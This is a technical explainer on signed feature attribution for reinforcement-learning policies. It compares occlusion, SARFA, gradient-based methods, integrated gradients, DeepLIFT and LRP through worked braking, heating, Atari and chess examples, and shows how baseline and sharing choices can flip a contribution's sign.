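# Signed feature attribution for reinforcement-learning decisions: which inputs support or oppose the chosen action

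## What a signed contribution to an action is

Signed feature attribution is a way to explain a single decision by a system trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with numerical rewards. Each input, such as a sensor reading or a pixel, gets a number. The number is positive if the input supported the chosen action and negative if it opposed it, and its size shows how strongly. If a driving controller brakes, for example, the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead might get a positive number, and a still generous gap between them a negative one.

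In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a system's overall behaviour, a sequence of interactions, or one action in one state. For single actions, the survey counts 54 works that weigh the features of the state and 31 that explain the action by its expected consequences, such as future rewards. Only some of the 54 use signed attribution. Thirty-two produce saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the system's input image and often show strength without direction. Grad-CAM, a gradient method behind several of these maps, sets negative values to zero in its last step, so its maps omit evidence against the action. Another 15 works use the general-purpose tools SHAP and LIME, which do return signed numbers.

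### States, policies and scores

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, sets out the standard vocabulary. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, while an *observation* may leave something out. An *input* is one component of the state that the policy receives, such as a sensor value, a pixel, an object or an extracted feature. The *policy* is the function, often a neural network, that maps the state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

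After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from that point on, usually with later ones discounted, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The *value* of a state is the expected return from following the policy from that state. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. Some systems have no separate policy network. They estimate a Q-value for every available action and take the action with the highest one.

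When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as brake, coast and accelerate, the network's last layer usually produces one *logit* per action, a score that can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 1.5 for braking, 0.5 for coasting and −1 for accelerating become probabilities of about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06.

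For continuous actions such as steering angles and motor torques, a common design has the network output a mean action and then draws the actual action from a bell curve around that mean. The probability of any exact action is generally zero, so there is no action probability to explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) therefore explains the mean action. A positive contribution to the mean does not always support the chosen action. If positive angles mean right, an input with a contribution of +3 degrees moved the steering to the right, but if the policy ended up steering left of its reference angle, that input opposed the chosen action.

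### Dividing one number among the inputs

An attribution method explains one number that the policy computes in a given state, such as the chosen action's logit, probability or Q-value. This number is the *explained output*. The method compares it with its value at a *baseline*, a reference that can be a fixed input or an average over states, and divides the difference among the inputs. Each input's share is its *signed contribution*. Most methods are designed to satisfy *efficiency*, also called completeness, which means that the contributions sum to the explained output minus its baseline value.

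A linear policy makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that a car scores braking as

braking score = 2 × closing speed − 1 × gap.

The designer has standardised both inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so 0 means an average reading and 1 means a reading one standard deviation above average. At a closing speed of 1 and a gap of 0.5, the score is 1.5. Each contribution is the coefficient times the input's value minus its baseline, which is zero for both inputs. Closing speed contributes 2 × (1 − 0) = +2 and the gap contributes −1 × (0.5 − 0) = −0.5. They sum to the full score of 1.5 because the score at the baseline is 0.

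In words, the car is closing faster than usual, which supports braking, and it has more room than usual, which opposes it.

### Three choices behind every sign

Whoever computes a signed contribution has to choose which output to explain, which baseline to use, and how to share credit when inputs interact. Changing any of these choices can reverse the contribution's sign, even if the policy and the state stay the same.

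An input's contribution can depend on which output is explained, even when the two candidate outputs rise and fall together. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives a case in which an input contributes exactly zero to a linear score but a positive amount to the probability computed from that score.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution. For the same braking policy and moment in traffic, moving the gap's baseline from 0 to 1 changes its contribution from −0.5 to −1 × (0.5 − 1) = +0.5. Closing speed still contributes +2, and the total rises to 2.5 because the score at the new baseline is −1. Both figures for the gap are correct, since it is wider than in average traffic, which counts against braking, but narrower than the new baseline, which counts in favour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual candidates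 for a baseline: all zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the kind of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. An engineer who accepts a software default of zero is also choosing a baseline, perhaps without noticing, and on unstandardised sensors zero may be a reading that never occurs.

The sharing rule comes into play once the effect of an input depends on another input. Let the braking score be

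3 × closing speed × lane − closing speed,

where lane is 1 if there is an obstacle in the car's own lane and 0 if there is none. At a closing speed of 1 with an obstacle in the lane, the score is 2. At a baseline of zero for both inputs it is 0, so there are 2 points to divide. Start at the baseline and bring in closing speed first: the score drops to −1, and closing speed gets −1. Bring in the lane signal first and closing speed second: the score goes from 0 to 2, and closing speed gets +2. The Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over all such orders, gives closing speed +0.5 and the lane signal +1.5. All of these splits add up to 2, so efficiency cannot settle which is right, and the sign for closing speed depends on the rule.

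The baseline and the sharing rule also affect each other. Sarpong and Commey's running example is the product of two inputs, each equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), both the Shapley value and integrated gradients (a method that adds up slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the state) give each input one half. From a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients gives the first input nothing and the second everything, because only the second input differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey break such choices down further, into five items that they want every study to report. They assume that the output being explained is a score for one target class, but for a policy, one must still choose whether to explain logits, probabilities or Q-values.

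### What a positive sign can mean

With the baseline at 1, the gap's contribution of +0.5 means only that the gap pushed the policy towards braking relative to that baseline. It does not mean that a larger gap would make braking more likely. A larger gap would lower the braking score, because the coefficient is −1. The calculation also doesn't measure whether the gap is good for the car.

An input's contribution to the output (its push) and the output's response to a small increase in that input (its slope) can have opposite signs, even in a linear policy. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives a two-input example where an input with coefficient −1 and value −1 contributes +1 to the prediction, although raising that input would reduce the prediction. Papers don't agree on terms for this distinction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based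 attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses "global" for an input's effect measured against a baseline and "local" for the output's response to a tiny change. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the terms in nearly the reverse way, calling the coefficient of a linear model the "global" attribution and the coefficient times the input the "local" one.

The 2017 paper adds that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. The two answers can still be different numbers, as −1 and +0.5 are for the same gap, but in a linear policy, dividing the contribution by the input's distance from the baseline gives the coefficient. This does not work for a curved function. Suppose two policies have closing speed as their only input. One sets the braking score equal to closing speed. The other sets it to closing speed × (3 − closing speed), which rises until 1.5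 and then falls, as it might if the car starts to prefer swerving. Both scores are 2 at a closing speed of 2 and 0 at a baseline of zero, so any method that satisfies efficiency must give closing speed a contribution of +2 in both. Yet a slight increase in speed from 2 raises the braking score in the linear policy and lowers it in the curved one.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the difficulty is general. Their result covers methods that satisfy efficiency and also treat inputs separately when the model just adds up their effects, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For classes of model as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the contributions cannot in general count on doing better than a random guess at whether the output rises or falls as one input increases near the current state. The theorem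 concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so the contributions may be more reliable for a particular trained policy. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and they advise querying the model directly. This is usually easy to do for a policy, by changing the input, running the network again and comparing the scores.

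A gradient gives the slope for very small changes, so it cannot substitute for a contribution. In a regression test in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), gradient methods gave the inputs with linear effects a relevance of about one throughout. This showed how sensitive the output was to each of those inputs, but not how much the input's actual value had added. Likewise, the braking policy's gradient is +2 for closing speed and −1 for the gap in every state, whether the road is empty or the car ahead is a metre away.

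An input can push the policy strongly towards an action without benefiting the agent. Beechey and colleagues show this with a vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the second, the sign points left and reads 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and arrives. The vehicle loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to the goal by a route of equal length.

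They then computed Shapley values at the first junction for three outputs: the probability of turning right, the vehicle's actual expected return compared with what it would get if it had to choose at this junction without the sign, and the estimate of the return that an observer might make from the sign.

| Explained output at the first junction | Value with the sign known | Baseline value | Contribution of direction | Contribution of distance |
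|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Expected return, given how the vehicle acts | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate of the return | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The same two inputs support the right turn, make no difference to the return, and lower the estimate of the return. Their contributions to the return are zero because the routes are equally long. Their contributions to the estimate are negative because a sign that points right and reads 10 miles identifies the junction farther from the goal, where the return is below the average for the two junctions.

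"Good for the agent" is therefore ambiguous as well. Beechey and colleagues also explain an agent that plays a small version of Mastermind, guessing a hidden code of two letters, each A or B. After its opening guess of AA, the agent receives a clue that one letter is in the right place. The clue contributes positively to the choice of the next guess and to the return the agent later earns, since it narrows down the code. But it contributes negatively to the estimate of the return, because two codes remain possible, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

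Going from one of these readings to another takes a separate calculation. In a game of Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues found that unopened squares hiding mines contributed negatively to the expected return. A natural explanation was that seeing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it. They checked this by computing each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square. These contributions were positive, which is consistent with the explanation, but this did not follow from the negative contributions to the return.

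## Removing an input and measuring the change

Occlusion is the most direct way to compute a signed contribution. Run the policy on the real state and note the explained output. Then overwrite one input with a stand-in value, called the *mask*, run the policy again, and subtract:

contribution of the input = output with the input − output with the input masked.

If removing an input lowers the braking score, the difference is positive and the input supported braking. If the score rises instead, the input opposed braking. Occlusion requires one extra run per input and no access to the policy's internals.

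In the linear braking policy, masking the gap with its average of 0 raises the score from 1.5 to 2, so the gap gets −0.5. Masking closing speed lowers the score to −0.5, so closing speed gets +2. These contributions are the same as before because masking replaces each input with its baseline value.

The agreement ends once inputs interact. In the policy with the lane signal, where the score is 3 × closing speed × lane − closing speed, masking closing speed takes the score from 2 to 0, and masking the lane signal takes it from 2 to −1. The contributions are +2 and +3, which sum to 5, although the state scores only 2 points more than the baseline. Occlusion credits each input with the change in score from adding it last, so the interaction is counted twice here and efficiency fails.

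### Good and bad objects

A single pixel of a video game means little to a viewer, so Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied occlusion to whole objects. Their main example is the Atari game Ms. Pacman, in which the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. A program first finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and marks the places that match closely. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour, and the network recomputes the Q-value of the chosen action. The object's contribution is

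w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a),

where s is the original frame, a is the chosen action and sₒ is the frame without the object. An *object saliency map* shows each object shaded according to its w.

On 100 hand-labelled frames from each of five games, everything the detector marked was a real object, but it missed between 4% and 12% of the objects, depending on the game. An object that the detector misses, such as a ghost, gets no attribution value. Li and colleagues count 2k runs of the network for k objects, but k + 1 would be enough, since the run on the original frame is the same for every object.

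They call an object with positive w "good" because it adds to the expected future reward, and one with negative w "bad" because removing it raises the Q-value. These labels describe the network's estimate of how the game will go, so they don't show whether the object favours the chosen move. A ghost can lower the Q-value of every move and still be the reason for running away.

The maps can help explain a mistake. Li and colleagues compared two networks on 1,000 states from a human player's game, and the two chose the same move in 98% of them. In one state where they disagreed, one network moved Ms. Pacman left, towards a ghost. That network's map highlighted a dot on the far side of the ghost but not the ghost itself, which suggests the ghost had little effect on the Q-value of going left.

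Whether people can use such maps is less clear. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) used the same formula and tested the maps on 40 participants. In one task, participants watched a clip and then judged whether a map belonged to it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second task, they predicted Ms. Pacman's next move. Those who saw maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between scenes. In one scene, 75% of the screenshot group expected Ms. Pacman to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected her to continue down towards some dots.

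### From signs to sentences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, converted the signs of attributions in Ms. Pacman into sentences. They computed Q(sₒ, a) − Q(s, a), which reverses the signs of the 2018 formula. If removing a ghost raises the Q-value from 10 to 14, the ghost gets −4 under the 2018 formula and +4 under theirs. Comparing maps from the two groups therefore requires checking the order of subtraction.

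The method fixes in advance the expected sign for each type of object. Removing a cherry, pellet, dot or edible ghost should lower the Q-value, so the numbers for these objects should be negative, and those for ordinary ghosts should be positive. The program multiplies the numbers for edible objects by −1, so that any object with the expected sign ends up with a positive number. Among objects within a set distance of Ms. Pacman, it keeps the four ghosts, edible ghosts, cherries or pellets with the highest positive numbers, and at most one dot.

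The program then compares these objects with the move. Approaching food or leaving a ghost counts as expected, and the reverse counts as unexpected. If a move does both, the sentence gives the expected part as the reason and the unexpected part as a result. For example, Ms. Pacman moves up to eat a dot and, as a result, approaches two ghosts. If nothing about the move is expected, the program skips the frame. Fewer than a quarter of the frames in each game met these rules.

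To cover the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second network on 19,419 examples of the rules' output. They scored it with BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. For single words, the network scored 0.714 on new games and 0.910 on the games it had trained on. For four-word sequences, it scored 0.501 on new games and 0.834 on the training games. These scores measure how well the network imitates the rules, not whether the rules are right.

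In an online survey with 150 usable responses, people rated how well an explanation fitted the current move on a scale from 1 to 7. Maps with rule-based sentences averaged 5.11, compared with 4.89 for maps alone. Maps with the trained network's sentences averaged 5.08, compared with 4.93 for maps alone. Both differences were statistically significant but small.

More seriously, the filter can hide a policy's mistakes from anyone auditing it. Suppose a network has wrongly learned to value a ghost. Removing the ghost then lowers the Q-value, so the ghost's number has the unexpected sign and the program leaves the ghost out of the sentence. The explanation will look sensible because it omits the evidence of the network's mistake.

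### How squaring loses the sign

The best-known removal method for Atari agents doesn't produce signs at all. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small region of the current frame, run the network again and compute

S = ½ × the sum, over all actions, of (logit before − logit after)².

They repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction and lay the resulting map over the frame. A second map shows the squared change in the network's estimate of the state's value. Squaring makes every score positive or zero, and the sum in the first map combines the change for the chosen action with the changes for all the others.

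The earlier car with logits of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which brakes with a probability of 0.69, shows how much this hides. Suppose that blurring three different regions has the following effects:

| Effect of blurring the region | Probability of braking afterwards | Region's role in the braking probability | Squared score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking logit falls by 1 | 0.45 | Supported braking | 0.5 |
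| Braking logit rises by 1 | 0.86 | Opposed braking | 0.5 |
| All three logits rise by 1 | 0.69 | None | 1.5 |

The supporting and opposing regions look identical on the map, and the region that makes no difference to the decision is the brightest. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) applied the same squaring to probabilities instead of logits. This would lower the third region's score to zero, but the supporting and opposing regions would both still get positive scores. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) still gives the squared formulas.

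Greydanus and colleagues wanted to see where a policy gets its information, and a map of how strongly each input affects the policy is enough for that. One could also recover the sign without running the network again, by subtracting the chosen action's logit in one run from its logit in the other and not squaring the difference. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found that the squared maps changed little when they replaced the weights of the network's output layer with random ones. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this, which is another reason to use its logit.

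Rescaling can also make a map's signs uninformative. The version of occlusion that Huber and colleagues used scores each region as 1 − Q(masked state). If the original Q-value is 5, a region whose removal lowers it to 4 scores −3, and a region whose removal raises it to 6 scores −5. The supporting region still scores higher, but both scores are negative, so their signs no longer distinguish support from opposition.

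### SARFA

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, objected that earlier maps highlighted inputs unrelated to the chosen action. Their example is a chess position in which White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every move worse, so w for the bishop move is large. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tests whether removing an input affects the chosen action in particular.

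First it turns the Q-values of all actions into probabilities with the softmax function and records how far the chosen action's probability falls when the input is gone:

Δp = P(chosen action, original state) − P(chosen action, state without the input).

Removing the white queen lowers all the Q-values by roughly the same amount, so the probabilities hardly move and Δp is near zero. Next, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies the softmax to the others alone, before and after the removal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how much this second set of probabilities changed: it is 0 if they stayed the same and has no upper limit. SARFA converts D to a number between 0 and 1 and combines it with Δp:

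K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is small if either one is. In the chess position, removing a certain black pawn makes an alternative move by the bishop more attractive. The chosen move's probability falls, but D is large, which makes K small and therefore S small.

Puri and colleagues define S as lying between 0 and 1. This holds if Δp is positive, but they give no rule for inputs whose removal makes the chosen action more probable, which have a negative Δp. With K = 0.5, the formula gives 0.33 for a Δp of +0.25, −1 for −0.25 and −4 for −0.4. It divides by zero at −0.5, and at −0.6 the score is +6, so an input that strongly opposed the action would rank above every input that supported it. SARFA's score is therefore not a signed contribution. The sign can instead be read from Δp, which is ordinary occlusion applied to the chosen action's probability.

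As a way of picking out important pieces, SARFA did well in chess. Forty strong amateurs tried to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a map of the pieces that mattered for the right move:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The last row needs caution because the paper's text describes those maps as marginally better than no map, but its figures contradict this. On 100 further puzzles, Puri and colleagues compared the maps with the pieces that three expert players had marked as important. SARFA's area under the curve was 0.92, where 1 means every marked piece ranks above every unmarked one and 0.5 is chance.

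For Go and Atari, the SARFA paper gives examples but no measurements. In one Go position, SARFA highlighted the four white stones that Black was trying to capture and the black stones around them, while the squared method highlighted almost the whole board. In Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, SARFA's maps covered smaller areas than the squared method's.

The chess results show that the maps match good players' judgments of what matters in a position. They are weaker evidence about how the program chose its move. Most of the chess work also used Stockfish 10, which searches ahead with hand-built rules for judging positions, rather than a learned policy.

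### When two inputs carry the same information

All of these methods remove one input, or one small region, at a time, and this fails when a second input can take over. Let the braking score be the larger of two obstacle signals, one from a radar and one from a camera:

score = max(x₁, x₂).

Suppose a car's braking score is max(radar, camera). Both signals are 1 and the baseline for each is 0, so the score is 1. Masking the radar gives max(0, 1) = 1, and masking the camera gives max(1, 0) = 1. Both inputs therefore get a contribution of zero, although the car is braking only because of them, and masking both would lower the score to 0.

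Redundancy can also affect the sign. Suppose the designer slightly distrusts the radar and uses the score 2 × max(x₁, x₂) − x₁. The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 when both signals are 1, so together they support braking. Masking the radar alone raises the score to 2, and masking the camera alone leaves it at 1. The radar therefore gets −1 and the camera 0, so neither input gets a positive number. Averaging over all subsets of inputs, as the Shapley value does, gives the radar 0 and the camera +1, which add up to the correct total of 1.

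Successive frames of a video game repeat much of the same information, because an object on the screen now was usually there a moment ago. The networks Greydanus and colleagues studied have a memory of earlier frames, but the method blurs only the current one. In Pong, they found that just before a winning shot the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. That may be right, but the map would look much the same if the network were tracking the ball closely and could already predict its path from earlier frames.

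### States the policy never met

A mask has to put something in the input's place, and the result may be a state that never occurs. If the car's radar reads two metres and the mask sets the camera's distance estimate to its average of forty metres, the policy receives contradictory readings. It was not trained to handle such a state, so the change in the score may reflect the contradiction more than the missing information. In chess, removing a king produces an illegal position, so Puri and colleagues excluded kings. They also note that their method can remove the paddle from Pong.

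Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring to reduce this problem. A grey square adds edges and a colour that were not in the picture, while blurring a ball leaves it in roughly the same place and only makes its exact position less clear. Even with blurring, the choice of mask can still affect the map. Huber and colleagues tested maps by starting from a fully masked screen and uncovering the highest-ranked pixels first. For Pac-Man, following occlusion maps made with black patches raised the Q-value much faster than following random maps when the hidden pixels were black, but not when they were random noise. Maps made with grey patches did well with noise and poorly with black, so each map showed how the network responds to one kind of mask.

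An input that already equals its mask gets a contribution of exactly zero, no matter how much the policy depends on it. For example, putting a black patch over a black part of the screen changes nothing. For the same reason, a method that removes chess pieces can't assign a contribution to an empty square, even if the move works only because the square is empty. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces to measure an empty square's contribution.

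### What has replaced single removals

Object saliency maps, squared maps and SARFA all date from 2017 to 2020. Recent methods for producing signed numbers tend to keep the removal step but apply it to many combinations of inputs. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, from 2025, uses this approach to divide a chess program's evaluation of a position among the pieces. It still cannot score the kings, and it requires a lot of computation because the 30 other pieces in the opening position have 2³⁰ subsets (about a billion), whereas removing them one at a time takes 31 runs. Other tools don't remove inputs. For example, *Visualise Heatmaps*, a guide for the chess-network toolkit lczerolens, uses Grad-CAM, whose maps have no negative values.

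Removing one input at a time is still a first check that takes little compute on a policy with a few dozen inputs. Masking pairs of inputs that are likely to duplicate each other, such as the radar and the camera, takes a few more runs and catches the simplest failures caused by redundancy.

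## Gradients, integrated gradients and local linear fits

Occlusion takes one extra run of the policy for every input. If the policy is a neural network, backpropagation (also used in training) computes the slope of the explained output with respect to every input in a single backward pass. Gradient methods use these slopes to calculate signed attributions. LIME, which needs no access to the network's internals, estimates similar attributions by fitting a linear model to the policy's outputs at nearby states.

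In the formulas below, f(x) is the explained output in the current state x, xᵢ is one input, and x′ is the baseline.

### The plain gradient

The gradient of input i is

∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ.

A positive gradient means that slightly increasing the input would raise the action's score. The gradient uses no baseline because it describes only how the score changes near the current state.

The gradient therefore misses effects that have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, once closing speed has pushed a braking score to its ceiling, its gradient is zero even though its total effect on the score is at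 its largest.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the state many times and averages the gradients. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so its sign still has a clear meaning. A common variant averages absolute values instead, which discards the sign. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) also averages absolute values, but of plain gradients, for a compressed-air controller.

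Gradients can show whether an input matters, although they don't measure its contribution. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* simulated data with 20 inputs, half of which affected the outcome. For linear effects, ranking the inputs by gradient size separated those that affected the outcome from the rest almost perfectly.

### Gradient times input

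Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives

xᵢ × ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ.

For a linear policy, gradient times input gives each input's exact contribution relative to a baseline of zero. For a nonlinear policy, it uses the slope at the current state as if that slope stayed the same all the way back to zero.

The sign of gradient times input therefore depends on where the measuring scale has its zero. Suppose a heating controller's score for switching on the heater falls by 1 for each 1 °C rise in outdoor temperature, which is currently −5 °C. Gradient times input is −1 × −5 = +5, so the temperature supports heating. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 23 and the slope is −5/9, which gives about −12.8, so the temperature now opposes heating.

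Standardised inputs avoid this problem because their zero doesn't depend on the unit. In the simulations of *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem*, most methods other than plain gradients agreed well on standardised inputs. Without scaling, methods with a zero baseline got worse as the effects became less linear. Using each input's mean as the baseline fixed this for the methods that accept a baseline. But the simulations scored methods by correlation, which doesn't change when all of an input's contributions shift by a constant, so they could not detect a shift that turned positive contributions negative.

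### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed following the slope along the whole way from the baseline to the current state:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered along the straight line from x′ to x. The integral is the average slope along this line, and the factor in front is the input's change from its baseline value. A positive sign means that this change raised the score on balance along this line. The explained output f can be one action's score or the difference between two actions' scores.

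The method satisfies efficiency, and the proof is short. Let g(α) be the score at fraction α of the way, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). Each input moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the IGᵢ on the right. The argument also covers ReLU networks, because their kinks don't affect the integral.

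The braking score from earlier is 3 × closing speed × lane − closing speed. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the slope at fraction α of the path is 3α − 1 for closing speed and 3α for the lane signal. The average slopes are 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the correct total of 2 and match the Shapley values.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input the whole contribution of 1, because that input is always the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input one half. If the score is changed slightly to min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1 × x₂, the methods disagree about the sign of the second input's contribution, which is −0.3 under integrated gradients and +0.2 under the Shapley value.

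The proof of efficiency holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the state, so every such path gives the same total, though it may divide that total differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove that four alternative sets of conditions each single out the method.

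### Four numbers for the same input

Let a policy with one input score an action as

f(x) = 4x − x².

The score rises to a peak of 4 at x = 2 and then falls. At the current input, x = 3, the score is 3 and the slope, 4 − 2x, is −2.

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 | Would a slightly larger input raise the score? |
| Gradient times input | 3 × −2 = −6 | How much would the score have changed from 0 to 3 if the slope had been −2 throughout? |
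| Integrated gradients from 0 | 3 × 1 = +3 | How much did the score change between an input of 0 and an input of 3? |
| Integrated gradients from 2 | 1 × −1 = −1 | How much did the score change between an input of 2 and an input of 3? |

In the third row, the slope falls from 4 to −2 along the way and averages 1. In the fourth, it falls from 0 to −2 and averages −1. All four results are correct. The input supports the action compared with an input of 0, opposes it compared with an input of 2, and would lower the score if it increased further. Only the −6 has little practical use, because its calculation assumes a constant slope that holds only at the current state.

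Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and too few steps can produce the wrong sign. Sundararajan and colleagues use the slope at the end of each step. In this example, with a baseline of 0 and m steps, their sum is 3 − 9/m. One step gives −6, the same as gradient times input, two steps give −1.5, and 20 steps give 2.55. It takes 60 steps to get within 5% of the true value, 3. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough for 5% accuracy. They recommend checking that the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if they don't.

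### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT is one of two older methods that work backwards through the network using their own rules. It runs the network on both the current state and the baseline and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then passes the difference in the output back layer by layer, replacing the slope used in backpropagation with the ratio of each neuron's change in output to its change in input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the ratio is 1/2 and the contribution is 1/2 × 2 = 1, whereas the gradient at that input is 0.

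Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score. Each neuron divides the amount it receives among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to the signals they send. A neuron that receives 2 points and has incoming signals of +3 and −1 passes back +3 and −1. If the signals are +3 and −2.9, they nearly cancel, and the same 2 points become +60 and −58. One variant limits these values by adding a small constant to the denominator, which is the sum of the signals. Another weights positive and negative signals differently and, at one setting, passes back only the positive ones. Readers therefore need to know which rule produced an LRP map before they look in it for evidence against an action.

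In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that neurons add to their inputs), basic LRP, standard DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, and integrated gradients from zero all reduce to gradient times input. Integrated gradients does so because the network's gradient is constant along any straight line out from zero. Most policy networks have bias terms, so the methods can give different attributions.

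Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP attributions depend on how a network is built. They construct two networks that give the same output for every input, yet each method assigns the inputs different contributions in the two networks. Two training runs could therefore produce the same policy but different explanations of its decisions. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because gradients depend only on the function the network computes.

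### Which baseline suits a controller

For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A policy may have no such input. To a driving policy, a black camera image could mean night or a broken camera, and in a video game black may be open space.

An input of zero can also have a specific meaning. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy that divides a radar's time between scanning and tracking up to five targets. The policy receives each target's estimated position in coordinates that place the radar at (0, 0), but it also receives (0, 0) for any target the radar isn't tracking. A zero baseline therefore compares the current state with one in which the radar tracks nothing. That comparison may be useful, but the baseline still gives the policy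 information.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline to a Pac-Man policy whose inputs mark where each kind of game element is. This baseline is an empty board without Pac-Man, and halfway along the path from it to the actual input, every pellet and ghost is half present. Training included no such boards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline isn't meaningful and that finding a better one is a challenge in reinforcement learning.

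They also tested how well attributions could reconstruct the policy's moves. Each input counted as a vote for the move to which it contributed most, with nearby inputs weighted more heavily. Occlusion matched the real moves best in most cases, while the gradient methods linked some food to moves that could not reach it. The baseline can't fully explain these errors, since plain gradients don't use one and made the same kind of mistake.

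Controllers offer better candidates than zero. Suppose the heating score also falls by 2 for every degree in the room, which is now at 19 °C:

| Baseline for room temperature | Contribution to heating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero: 0 °C | −38 | The room is warmer than freezing |
| Set point: 21 °C | +4 | The room is colder than the target |
| Previous reading: 18 °C | −2 | The room has warmed since the last step |
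| Average reading: 20 °C | +2 | The room is colder than usual |

The set point, the value the controller is trying to hold, is a good baseline for explaining why the controller is correcting now. Only controlled quantities have a set point, so the outdoor temperature needs a different baseline.

With the previous state as the baseline, the attributions explain why the score changed since the last step. Any input that stayed constant gets zero attribution, even if it is the only reason the heater is still on.

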